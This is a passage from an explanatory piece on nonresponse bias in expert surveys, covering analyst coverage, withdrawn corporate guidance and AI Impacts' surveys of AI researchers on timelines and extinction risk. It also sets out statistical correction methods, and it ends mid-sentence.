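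Selective silence is only one reason analysts' forecasts are too high. Some analysts may inflate their numbers to win business, and analysts as a group are slow to absorb bad news. Francis and colleagues tested these explanations together on forecasts from 1980 to 1996, and included companies with no published forecast. Companies that went on to earn poor profits were more likely to have no forecast at all than to have one that turned out accurate or too low. This held in 12 of the 17 years. Slow reactions and the prospect of trading commissions each contributed separately to the optimism.

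### Predicting profits from silence

If analysts drop companies because of bad news that they haven't published, a drop should predict poor profits even when the last rating is known. Sun and Liu compared dropped companies with those that had the same rating and kept their analyst. These are the typical returns on equity, in points above the industry median:

| Rating | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|
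| Strong buy | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Buy | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Hold | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Sell | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Strong sell | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The gap disappears at "strong sell", as one would expect if an analyst who has already published the worst rating has nothing left to hide. However, ratings and drops together accounted for less than 1% of the variation in companies' later profits. A drop is therefore informative on average across thousands of companies but weak evidence about any one of them. Sun and Liu's results for share prices were also mixed.

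Investors learn that an analyst has dropped a company only after a delay, because analysts issue no rating when they stop covering it. Scherbina (2008), in *Suppressed Negative Information and Future Underperformance*, used the proportion of a company's analysts who had stopped revising their annual earnings forecasts as an earlier sign. A higher proportion predicted disappointing earnings and a fall in the share price around the announcement. Other investors had evidently missed this sign, though institutions tended to sell as the proportion rose. Their selling fits McNichols' guess about phone calls, but they may have reached the same view on their own.

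Low coverage also reveals more when a company would normally have more analysts. It means little that a tiny company has none, but more that a company has three when it would usually have ten. Lee and So (2017), in *Uncovering expected returns*, estimated the normal level of coverage for over 4,000 companies a month from their size, how actively investors traded their shares, and past returns. They then ranked companies by how far actual coverage was above or below that level. Shares in the top tenth outperformed those in the bottom tenth by about 0.8 percentage points a month, which would come to roughly 10% over a year if it lasted. Coverage without this adjustment didn't predict returns. Part of the gap comes from companies with unusually heavy coverage, so silence accounts for only some of it.

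### Companies that stop forecasting their own profits

Many American companies publish forecasts of their own earnings, called "guidance". In December 2002 Coca-Cola announced that it would stop, saying it wanted investors to focus on long-run performance, and other well-known companies followed. In *Is Silence Golden?*, Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal (2006) found 96 companies that publicly gave up quarterly guidance between October 2000 and January 2006. They started in October 2000 because a new regulation began restricting companies' private briefings to analysts that month, so a company that stopped publishing guidance couldn't easily keep giving it privately.

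The companies that stopped had performed poorly on the stock market over the previous year. Their share prices fell by an average of 4.8% in the three days around the announcement, and those with larger falls did worse afterwards, so investors were broadly right to treat the announcement as bad news. Analysts kept following these companies, but their forecasts became less accurate and varied more from analyst to analyst, compared with forecasts for similar companies that hadn't stopped, even though the companies put more information in their earnings announcements.

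The published version, *Is silence golden?* (2011), gives two reasons why companies announced that they would stop giving earnings guidance. Some expected to have no good news to report, while others had long-term investors who cared less about quarterly figures. The 2006 draft had found no evidence of the second reason. If the second reason is real, Coca-Cola's explanation could be true of some companies, and investors who mark down every company that stops will be treating those companies unfairly.

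Most companies that stop giving routine quarterly guidance don't announce it. *To Guide or Not to Guide?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) describes 222 that stopped between 2002 and early 2005, only a few of which said so publicly. Investors seem to be worse at noticing this kind of silence. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of companies that give no guidance, found that share prices didn't fully reflect what the missing forecast implied.

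Silence is also harder to interpret when many people have a good excuse for it. Many companies withdrew their guidance during the COVID-19 pandemic, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Management Guidance Withdrawals During the Pandemic* (2021) treats these withdrawals as similar, but not identical, to stopping guidance in normal times. In Dye's terms, investors had reason to believe that many managers didn't know what their companies would earn, so a manager who knew to expect a bad year could withdraw guidance without standing out.

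### When silence can be read

Investors can learn from an analyst's silence. Her name is on her earlier reports, so they can eventually see that she has stopped publishing. She was forecasting the company's earnings until recently, so she probably still has a view. She also has well-known reasons to hide a low forecast and hardly any to hide a high one. Her silence therefore suggests a low forecast, unless she stopped because her employer closed its research department.

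Readers of an anonymous survey of fusion scientists have almost none of this information. They don't know who ignored the invitation. Many of those who did may never have had a probability in mind, which puts this case near the bottom row of the table of informed managers, where silence means very little. It's also unclear whether the scientists would rather hide high forecasts or low ones.

Anonymity also removes the pressure to answer. The £80 company proves its value because investors would otherwise underpay for its shares. A fusion sceptic who deletes the survey email loses nothing if readers conclude that the profession is optimistic, so other people's answers give her no reason to respond.

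Naming the experts isn't enough to explain their silence. Members of the Chicago economists' panel who don't answer are probably busy, and if some are avoiding awkward topics, nobody knows which answers they would have found awkward. The ECB's forecasters are anonymous to the public, yet their silence is a little easier to interpret because they tend not to respond when they are uncertain. Even so, their uncertainty gives readers no reason to raise or lower the panel's inflation forecast.

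## Surveys of AI researchers with low response rates

AI Impacts, which runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, has the name of everyone it wrote to, so it can look up where those who didn't reply work and how often other scientists cite them. It can't look up their opinions, which are what the survey's best-known result measures. The median respondent puts the chance that advanced AI leads to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Most of the researchers never answered, and critics suspect that the worried ones were more likely to reply.

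### Four rounds

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, so it doesn't have to judge who is an expert. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of them, because another team was surveying the other half. In 2023 it added four venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 authors, though 1,607 of the emails bounced or failed.

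| Round | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | tens of thousands | 1,580 | probably 8% or less |

The 2016 figures are from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and those for the next two rounds are from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025). The 15% response rate for 2023 leaves out emails that failed. It would be just under 13% if it counted every author AI Impacts wanted to reach. The 2024 rate is an estimate. AI Impacts has mentioned writing to tens of thousands of people that year, and if it wrote to 20,000, the 1,580 replies would be a response rate of 8%.

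The 2023 email described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people would decide whether to take part before they knew the questions. In a test of payment, AI Impacts offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003, and the paid group replied at a substantially higher rate. It then offered everyone $50, or a donation of the same value, for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Researchers who find the questions silly may still answer them for $50, and an unpaid survey is most likely to miss those researchers. Everyone also got an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders, but most had only nine days to reply.

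One of the main survey questions is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the combined forecast for an even chance of it as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts titled its 2024 results "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the date moved earlier again.

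The 2023 survey covered more venues than the 2022 survey, but this doesn't seem to explain much of the 13-year change between them, because the 2023 participants who had published at the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. Geography can't explain all of the change either. Participants who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else, so even a shift from no such participants to only such participants would have moved the date by about 11 years.

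The 2024 change is harder to trust because the response rate seems to have fallen by about half. If the people who stopped replying were mostly those who expected slow progress, the forecast date would have moved even if nobody changed their mind. FRI's method of comparing the same people's answers over time would show whether those who replied to both surveys changed their minds.

### Why so few people answered each question

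Only 655 of the 2,778 participants in 2023 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similar within 100 years. Hardly any of the others refused. AI Impacts wrote three versions of the question and gave each participant one of them at random:

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
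| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first version, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Together the three versions got 2,637 answers, from 95% of participants. The survey also randomly assigned each participant four of 39 tasks to forecast, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, so each task got around 250 forecasts. Random assignment also lets AI Impacts check whether wording matters. It evidently does, since the median was higher for a catastrophe caused by loss of control than for AI catastrophe in general, which includes it.

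Participants rarely chose to skip a question, and the average answer rate was 96%. AI Impacts also calculated a worst case, in which the least worried 5% quit before the end and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the extinction question. The true median among participants would then be the figure now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

The 2022 round can't pass such a strict test, because only 73% of the people who started it finished. If everyone who dropped out had been less worried than the median finisher, the true median on a question at the end of the survey would be at about the 32nd percentile of the recorded answers. That assumption is very pessimistic, but the reassurance about dropout applies only to 2023.

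Participants forecast each milestone by giving three pairs of years and probabilities. In 2023, AI Impacts excluded about 1,360 of the 17,793 sets of answers, or 7.6%, because they were incomplete, weren't numbers, or gave probabilities that fell over time. These also count as item nonresponse, and there were more of them than the 4% skip rate would suggest. AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years, which kept the strongest sceptics who replied in the aggregate.

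One question required participants to divide 100% among five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", before they could continue. The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A participant with no opinion might have put 20% on each outcome, just as people with no idea write 50% when there are only two. Not many can have done so, because the mean for "extremely bad" was 9% in 2023.

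### Who didn't reply

The larger problem is the 85% who gave no answers. To learn about them, AI Impacts drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. It used public information to record each person's gender, region, citations, and PhD start year, and whether they worked at a company or a university.

Company researchers were 61% as common among the respondents as among the nonrespondents. That can be turned into a response rate. Overall there were 15 respondents for every 85 nonrespondents, so among company researchers there were about 15 × 0.61 = 9.2 for every 85, which makes a response rate of about 10%. The same calculation gives 10% for women, who were 66% as common among respondents. (AI Impacts' FAQ describes the 66% as women's rate relative to the base rate, which comes to almost the same thing.) The estimates for highly cited and Asian researchers come directly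 from how likely they were to reply compared with the base rate:

| Group | Estimated response rate | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| All invited | 15% | |
| Company researchers | 10% | Median extinction risk still at least 5% |
| Women | 10% | Less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
| Researchers with over 1,000 citations | 10% | Hardly at all on extremely bad outcomes |
| People who studied in Asia as undergraduates | 13% | Earlier dates and higher extinction risk |

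The bias formula shows how much these differences matter. Of the participants who gave a date for high-level machine intelligence and whose region is known, 39% had studied in Asia. Since they replied at 84% of the base rate, they must have made up about 46% of the people invited. The survey is therefore missing 7 percentage points of a group that expects the technology 11 years sooner, so the reported date is too late by

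0.074 × 11 ≈ 0.8 years

Dividing the covariance between response propensity and forecast by the average propensity gives the same answer, a nonresponse bias of less than a year. Question wording had a much larger effect. Half the participants gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the others gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The date with a 50% chance was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. When AI Impacts asked about automating all tasks, the 50% date was 2047, and when it asked about automating all occupations, it was 2116.

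Women's lower response rate matters even less, because they were only around a tenth of the people invited. If their average estimate of extinction risk were ten percentage points lower than men's, the overall mean would fall by about 0.3 points if they replied at the same rate as men.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) concludes that seniority had little effect on views about extremely bad outcomes, and only the figures for experience are a little less reassuring than that. Among participants with over 1,000 citations, 59.0% gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all participants. But the share falls steadily with time in the field, from 54.4% of people with at least five years to 48.0% of those with at least twenty, whose median was therefore below 5%. These veterans would have to be badly under-represented to change the overall figure noticeably.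 If they were a tenth of those invited and only a twentieth of those who replied, correcting for this would reduce the 57.8% by about half a point.

All these corrections still assume that, within each group, the people who replied think like the people who didn't.

### The critics' case

When Grace presented the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called lilly objected that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and would probably have answered differently from those who responded. The commenter acknowledged that the organisers had tried to reduce this problem, but doubted the value of a survey with a 15% response rate.

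Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey to the effective altruism movement and reports criticism that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. Researchers who know the organisers' reputation can guess what the questions will be about even if the invitation is vague.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The surveys could over-represent worried researchers at the same time, since someone who expects very powerful AI soon has more reason to be both excited and afraid. In that case, the reported dates would be too early and the reported risk too high.

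How strong would the selection have to be? On the compulsory question, 57.8% of participants gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave them at least a 10% chance. Each column below shows the true share among everyone invited if the people in that group replied more often than the rest:

| How often they replied, compared with the rest | Gave at least 5% | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
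| Equally often | 58% | 38% |
| 1.4 times as often | 49% | 30% |
| Twice as often | 41% | 23% |
| Three times as often | 31% | 17% |
| Five times as often | 22% | 11% |

If the more worried researchers were just under 1.4 times as likely to reply as the less worried, they would make up less than half of everyone invited, and the median for the whole group would be below 5%. At an overall response rate of 15%, about 17% of the more worried and about 13% of the less worried would have replied. That gap is smaller than the one between company and university researchers, and the overall response rate would not reveal it. The median therefore depends on opinion having had almost no effect on who replied.

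A weaker claim, that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, holds whatever the nonrespondents think. About 1,560 researchers who had recently published at leading venues gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Even if every other person on the list would have given a lower chance, those 1,560 would be more than 8% of everyone on the list.

### The organisers' reply

AI Impacts points out that a 15% response rate isn't unusual. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but it predicted a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the survey was carelessly run, but a survey with a typical response rate can still be biased.

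AI Impacts' best evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce its result comes from participants who had thought little about the subject. It asked participants how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% said "a great deal". Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all participants. If enthusiasts had raised the overall median, this group's median should have been lower.

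People who had thought a great deal about the subject could have raised the mean by replying more often than others, though not by much. If they were three times as likely to reply, they would make up 3.7% of those invited, compared with 10.3% of respondents. If their average estimate were 30% and everyone else's 15%, their higher response rate would have raised the overall mean by only about one percentage point.

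This check is good evidence against the suspicion that AI safety researchers flooded the survey, but it is much weaker against lilly's objection. Some researchers have thought little about smarter-than-human machines because they consider them far-fetched, and others because they have been busy. If the first kind deleted the invitation more often, respondents in the "very little" group would be more open to the idea than nonrespondents, and their 5% would be too high for the same reason as everyone else's.

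AI Impacts also doubts that its name has much influence. In 2022 it sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford University, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a group well known for warning about AI) and none at all. All the versions drew similar response rates. Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. Even a careful experiment would have needed to compare the answers received under each logo, because a logo that attracts ten worried researchers and puts off ten unworried ones leaves the response rate unchanged.

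There is better evidence on what people did once they saw the questions. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. AI Impacts concludes that few people can have left in protest. Its reasoning is sound, but in the worst case, where all 492 would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to about 49%. The share would stay above half if a few dozen of the 492 were worried, or were just busy researchers with typical views.

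The low dropout rate is also evidence against a larger boycott. If many researchers had refused because they guessed the survey was about extinction, others who hadn't guessed should have quit when they found out, and hardly any did. One weakness of this argument is that someone who has already answered ten questions and wants the $50 has a reason to finish that someone reading the invitation doesn't have.

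The closest thing to direct evidence is the explanations twelve nonrespondents gave in 2024. One worried about advocacy for slowing AI down, and another objected that attention to long-term risks would come at the expense of "systemic problems". AI Impacts thinks objections like these might account for about 10% of nonrespondents at most, and that even this would have a small effect.

If 10% of nonrespondents were objectors who would all have given less than 5%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to 53%, and the median would stay at 5%. That share would no longer be a majority if objectors were about 16% of nonrespondents. Of the twelve people who clicked the link to explain themselves, two (17%) were objectors. Even if the twelve were a random sample of nonrespondents, the true share of objectors could easily be anywhere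 from 2% to 48%, and people who click such a link are unlikely to be representative of people who ignore emails.

The organisers have a good answer to the accusation that activists produced the result, but only suggestive evidence against mild selection by opinion. AI Impacts calls it "highly implausible" that researchers strongly motivated by concern about extinction produced the 5% median, and the evidence supports that. It doesn't rule out a true median of 3% or 4%, but the difference matters little, because changing the wording of the question moved the median from 5% to 10%.

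Researchers from Asia replied less often and gave higher median estimates of extinction risk, so correcting for geography would, if anything, make the survey's results slightly more pessimistic.

### Asking the sceptics to answer

Other organisers have recruited AI experts differently. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a poll that they ran in 2012 and 2013. Instead of hiding the subject, they told people what the poll was about and urged them to respond, "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Their letter also said that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered. That is stricter than it needs to be, but they were right to worry, because their four groups replied at very different rates:

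| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year for an even chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of a Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |

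People who attend conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of task, presumably think it worth discussing. They made up a fifth of those invited to the survey but 42% of those who replied. The median forecast among all respondents was 2040, the same as the conference attendees' median and ten years earlier than that of the most cited researchers.

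The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire and told them it was biased and a waste of time. They then picked 28 nonrespondents at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited list, and emailed them personally to ask for their answers. The three who replied all expected human-level AI earlier than the average of their group, so the check didn't support the idea that nonrespondents expected later dates.

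Following up with a random sample of nonrespondents is a better method than comparing their citations because it can reveal opinions, but here it revealed very few. The 25 people who also ignored a personal request probably include those with the strongest objections, and the three extra answers are no evidence about Dreyfus's view.

### A larger survey with a lower response rate

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, about 50% more than AI Impacts did in 2023. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought they were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The team's own account, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers no. It says the replies to an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", were very different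 from the familiar story of computer scientists fixated on existential threats.

According to AI Impacts, the response rate was 4%, the organisers don't report any attempt to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, and they excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is a competitor, but these criticisms of method can be checked. At a 4% response rate, the worst-case bounds on the 54% run from 2% to 98%. At 15% they would run from 8% to 93%, which is not much better, so neither survey's response rate is enough to show that its results are representative.

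The surveys also disagree less than the headlines imply. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of participants thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, which is consistent with O'Donovan and colleagues' 54%. Of the eleven scenarios AI Impacts listed, the spread of false information worried the most people, with 86% rating it a substantial or extreme concern. A researcher can name misinformation as her greatest worry and also put a 5% chance on human extinction. She would seem unconcerned about extinction if a survey asked only an open question about her worries, and preoccupied with it if a survey asked only for the probability.

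Different response rates could explain a contradiction between two surveys, but first there has to be one. These surveys mostly asked about different things.

### Panels and audiences without a guest list

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed the field for a 2025 report by its presidential panel on the future of AI research. It got 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics, and 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. With a few hundred answers, chance could shift that figure by about four points either way, but the mix of respondents could shift it by much more, since few respondents came from the companies whose business is scaling up current approaches.

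A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a public event about AI at Harvard University, which used a version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

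The Harvard survey's organisers give several reasons for the gap besides who attended. Their question specified that AI development would be "unimpeded", participants picked a range instead of typing a number, the two populations were different, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys. But people who attend an evening event about existential risk are more likely than most to take it seriously, and nobody can calculate how much more likely. AI Impacts can compare its respondents with a list of 18,459 people. A public event has no such list, so it has no identifiable absentees and no meaningful response rate.

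Critics accuse AI Impacts of producing results like the Harvard audience's. Its survey's median was a tenth of the audience's, which is weak evidence in the survey's favour. If most of its respondents had been people with a strong interest in extinction, their answers should have been closer to the audience's.

### Researchers at the leading AI companies

When AI Impacts compared respondents with nonrespondents, the largest difference was between researchers at companies and those at universities. The company group includes people at banks, car makers and small start-ups. The best evidence on the few companies that build the most advanced models comes from FRI's longitudinal panel, where their staff were about 0.4 times as likely as other people to answer. Both findings suggest that these researchers are less likely to reply, but neither directly measures how many of them ignored AI Impacts.

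AI Impacts finds the experts it surveys through their publications, so it can miss engineers who have none, perhaps because their employers keep their work secret. Engineers who were never invited aren't nonrespondents, so comparing respondents with nonrespondents won't show that they are missing.

The company staff missing from these surveys seem to expect faster progress than the people who answer. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, with American adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, against 5% of American workers. University AI researchers probably fall somewhere between the two groups, so the gap between company staff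 and the people who answer expert surveys should be smaller than these figures.

How much the absence of these researchers distorts a survey depends on what the survey is for. It hardly affects a measure of the field's opinion, because there are so few of them. Suppose they are 5% of the field and none of them reply, and that 91% of them expect some achievement by 2030, compared with 60% of other researchers. The true figure for the whole field is then 61.6%, and the survey reports 60%.

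Nonresponse could matter more for accuracy, since these people have seen models that the public hasn't. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and someone who had expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

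Company leaders differ from the engineers who ignore surveys, and they make their forecasts in public, with investors listening. Progress was also very fast in the period Todd examined, which favours whoever forecast the most progress. But his results suggest that AI researchers' average forecast can underestimate the pace of progress partly because the people with the best view of the technology didn't contribute to it.

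Interviews are another way to reach researchers who don't answer surveys. Someone who deletes a mass email may agree to talk when asked personally. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Such interviews can show why company researchers expect what they do, but 25 people chosen by the interviewers can't show what share of their colleagues agree.

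## Estimating what the missing experts would have said

Organisers who want the view of a whole profession have to guess at the people who ignored them. A standing panel can draw on its members' earlier forecasts, but a one-off survey has none, so its organisers need some other evidence. They have six main methods:

| Method | What the organisers need | What they get | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
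| Weighting | Facts about everyone invited, such as their employer | A corrected average | People with the same recorded traits think alike, whether or not they replied |
| Comparing early and late repliers | The date of each reply | A trend to extend to people who never replied | Those people resemble the late repliers, and nobody's view changed in the meantime |
| Follow-up sample | Money to chase a few nonrespondents, picked at random | A direct estimate of nonrespondents' views | The few who refuse again aren't very different |
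| Randomised payments | Two or more payments, assigned by lot | A test of whether opinion affects who replies | Money changes who replies but not what they say |
| Selection model | Usually a randomised payment or reminder, and a formula | A corrected average | The formula also holds for people no offer could reach |
| Sensitivity analysis | The answers and the weights | The strength of selection that would overturn the result | Nothing about the real strength, which readers must judge |

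### Weighting

Weighting, which FRI used for its panel, makes the mix of respondents match the mix of people invited. Suppose the fusion institute invites 100 university engineers, whose forecasts average 16%, and 100 company engineers, whose forecasts average 24%. Everyone says either 10% or 30%, and the true average is 20%. The table compares two ways in which people might decide whether to reply:

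| Who replies | University replies | Company replies | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of university and 20% of company engineers, whatever they think | 60, averaging 16% | 20, averaging 24% | 18% | 20% |
| In each group, optimists reply twice as often as sceptics (80% against 40% at universities, 20% against 10% at companies) | 52, averaging 19.2% | 17, averaging 26.5% | 21.0% | 22.9% |

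Weighting recovers the truth in the first case but makes the error larger in the second. There, the sample had too many university engineers, which pulled the plain average down, and too many optimists, which pushed it up. These errors partly cancelled, and weighting removes only the first.

This happens in real surveys too. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examines a Norwegian survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. The national statistics office could match everyone it invited to government records, including those who didn't reply. Among respondents offered the most money to take part, the share who had lost their jobs was 2.1 percentage points too high. Weighting by age, gender, schooling and immigration status raised the error to 4.6 points.

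Weighting by more traits doesn't always help. Hartman and Huang (2022) note in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* that many American pollsters began weighting by education after their errors in 2016, and then had some of their worst errors in 40 years in 2020. The likely cause was a trait that nobody had measured. In expert surveys, the obvious candidate for such a trait is the opinion being surveyed.

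### Early and late repliers

Someone who answers only after a third reminder nearly didn't answer, so late repliers may resemble the people who never replied. If fusion engineers who answered the first email gave an average forecast of 15% and those who needed reminders gave 12%, the average among those who never replied may have been lower still.

Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024), in *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses*, applied a formal version of this to a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey that repeatedly asked undergraduates whether they intended to become entrepreneurs. About 15% replied. Among men, 37.8% of early repliers and 36.6% of late repliers said yes, compared with 16.9% and 18.0% among women. The raw gap between men and women was 20 percentage points. The paper's headline corrected estimate is 18 points, but one simple version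 of its model gives 12. The correction uses the small differences between early and late repliers to draw conclusions about the 85% who never replied, and Harris and colleagues acknowledge that they are extrapolating far beyond their data.

They also show that the method fails if people's answers drift over time, even if the organisers decide at random who gets reminders. This is a serious problem for forecasts, because news can change them. If a company announces a successful reactor test between the first email and the second reminder, late repliers may be more optimistic only because they answered later. AI Impacts closed its 2023 survey to most researchers after nine days, which left little time for such news. An institute that needs longer could send half its invitations two weeks after the rest, when the first group is getting reminders. Comparing the early repliers in each half would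 then show how much views had moved.

### Paying a random few to answer

The most direct way to learn what nonrespondents think is to choose some at random and try much harder to get their answers. Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, traces this method to Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz in 1946. It lets an organiser spend the remaining budget on a few people instead of sending everyone another email.

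Take 200 fusion experts, of whom 60 reply with an average forecast of 20%. The institute picks 35 of the 140 others at random, phones them, and offers $300 for answering this one question. Suppose 28 accept and their average is 8%. They were picked at random, so they can stand in for all 140:

(60 × 20% + 140 × 8%) ÷ 200 = 11.6%

Averaging all 88 replies together would give 16.2%, because the 28 would count only for themselves. Each of them should count five times.

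Seven of the 35 experts in the follow-up still refused, and they represent 28 of the 200. If all 28 would have said 0%, the average is 10.5%, and if all would have said 100%, it is 24.5%. Before the follow-up, the same worst-case range was 6% to 76%. Sampling error adds about two and a half points either way if the 28 forecasts collected in the follow-up have a standard deviation of 10 points.

The follow-up cost $8,400. That would have paid 168 people $50 each, but $50 got AI Impacts a response rate of only 15%.

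The method depends on a high response in the second round. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey in two American states, where 27% and 39% of people replied. The organisers drew a random sample of 1,300 nonrespondents, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and heard from more than 90%. When Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails to 28 AI experts who hadn't replied, only three answered. At that rate, a second round would narrow the fusion institute's 70-point range to about 62 points.

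Experts may be harder to persuade than households, and no payment will persuade someone whose employer forbids them to answer. But a ten-minute phone call with a colleague they respect might work where money doesn't, and the organisers need only a few dozen such calls.

### Randomised payments

Organisers can also learn about selection by offering people different, randomly assigned payments. Random assignment makes the groups similar before the invitations go out. If their average answers then differ by more than chance would explain, opinion or circumstances must have affected who replied, unless the money changed what people said.

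The Norwegian survey worked this way. In April 2020 the statistics office drew a random sample of 10,000 adults and invited most of them to answer online. Each had a 0%, 1%, 5%, 7% or 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Dutz and colleagues grouped these into no, low and high incentives:

| Incentive | Share who took part | Participants who had applied for unemployment benefits | Participants' earnings before lockdown, compared with the whole population |
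|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 7.5% | 18% higher |
| High | 51.6% | 10.4% | 30% higher |

The first two columns are enough to work out who the money brought in. Of every 100 people offered nothing, 45.7 took part, and 3.4 of those had applied for benefits. Of every 100 offered the high incentive, 51.6 took part, including 5.4 applicants. The extra 5.9 participants therefore included about two applicants, or a third, compared with 7.5% of those who would answer for nothing. (This assumes that nobody who would answer for free refuses when offered money.)

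The earnings column comes from government records, and it shows that paying more made the sample less representative, although more people replied.

Dutz and colleagues found a likely reason when they looked at reminders. People who took part because of the money had earned more before the lockdown than the other participants, while people who answered after a late reminder had earned less. They concluded that some nonparticipants saw the invitation and decided it wasn't worth their time, while others never saw it. An expert survey probably has both kinds. Researchers can learn more about people who decline by offering money, and more about people who missed the invitation by sending reminders.

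Few organisers of expert surveys have randomised payments. The nearest example is Myers and Tham's survey of American professors, reported in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023). They emailed 131,672 people and randomly assigned each to get no incentive, a gift-card lottery, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, or both, along with up to two reminders. Only 1.9% of those who got no incentive and no reminder completed the survey, compared with about 4.5% of those who got both incentives and two reminders. Most of the increase came from the reminders. The main questions were about the professors' preferences for research grants, so the survey provides little evidence on whether experts' opinions affect which of them make forecasts.

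Grace and colleagues report that AI Impacts' randomised test of its $50 payment ended after four days. We can use only the answers from those four days to check whether the money attracted researchers with different views, and there can't have been many answers.

Small surveys can't reveal much this way. Suppose 100 fusion experts get a low offer and 20 reply, while another 100 get a high offer and 40 reply. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone will typically put the two averages 5.5 points apart. With 10,000 experts invited to each group and the same reply rates, the typical gap is about half a point. Dutz and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that had found little sign of selection, and concluded that for all but one of its questions it had been too small to detect a difference that mattered.

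### Selection models

A test for selection isn't enough for the organisers to correct the average, because the correction requires a theory of how people who wouldn't respond to any offer differ from those who replied.

Suppose an institute invites 20,000 engineers and gives half of them a low offer and half a high one. With the low offer, 20% reply, and their forecasts average 15%. With the high offer, 40% reply, averaging 13.5%. The engineers who replied only because of the higher offer must then average

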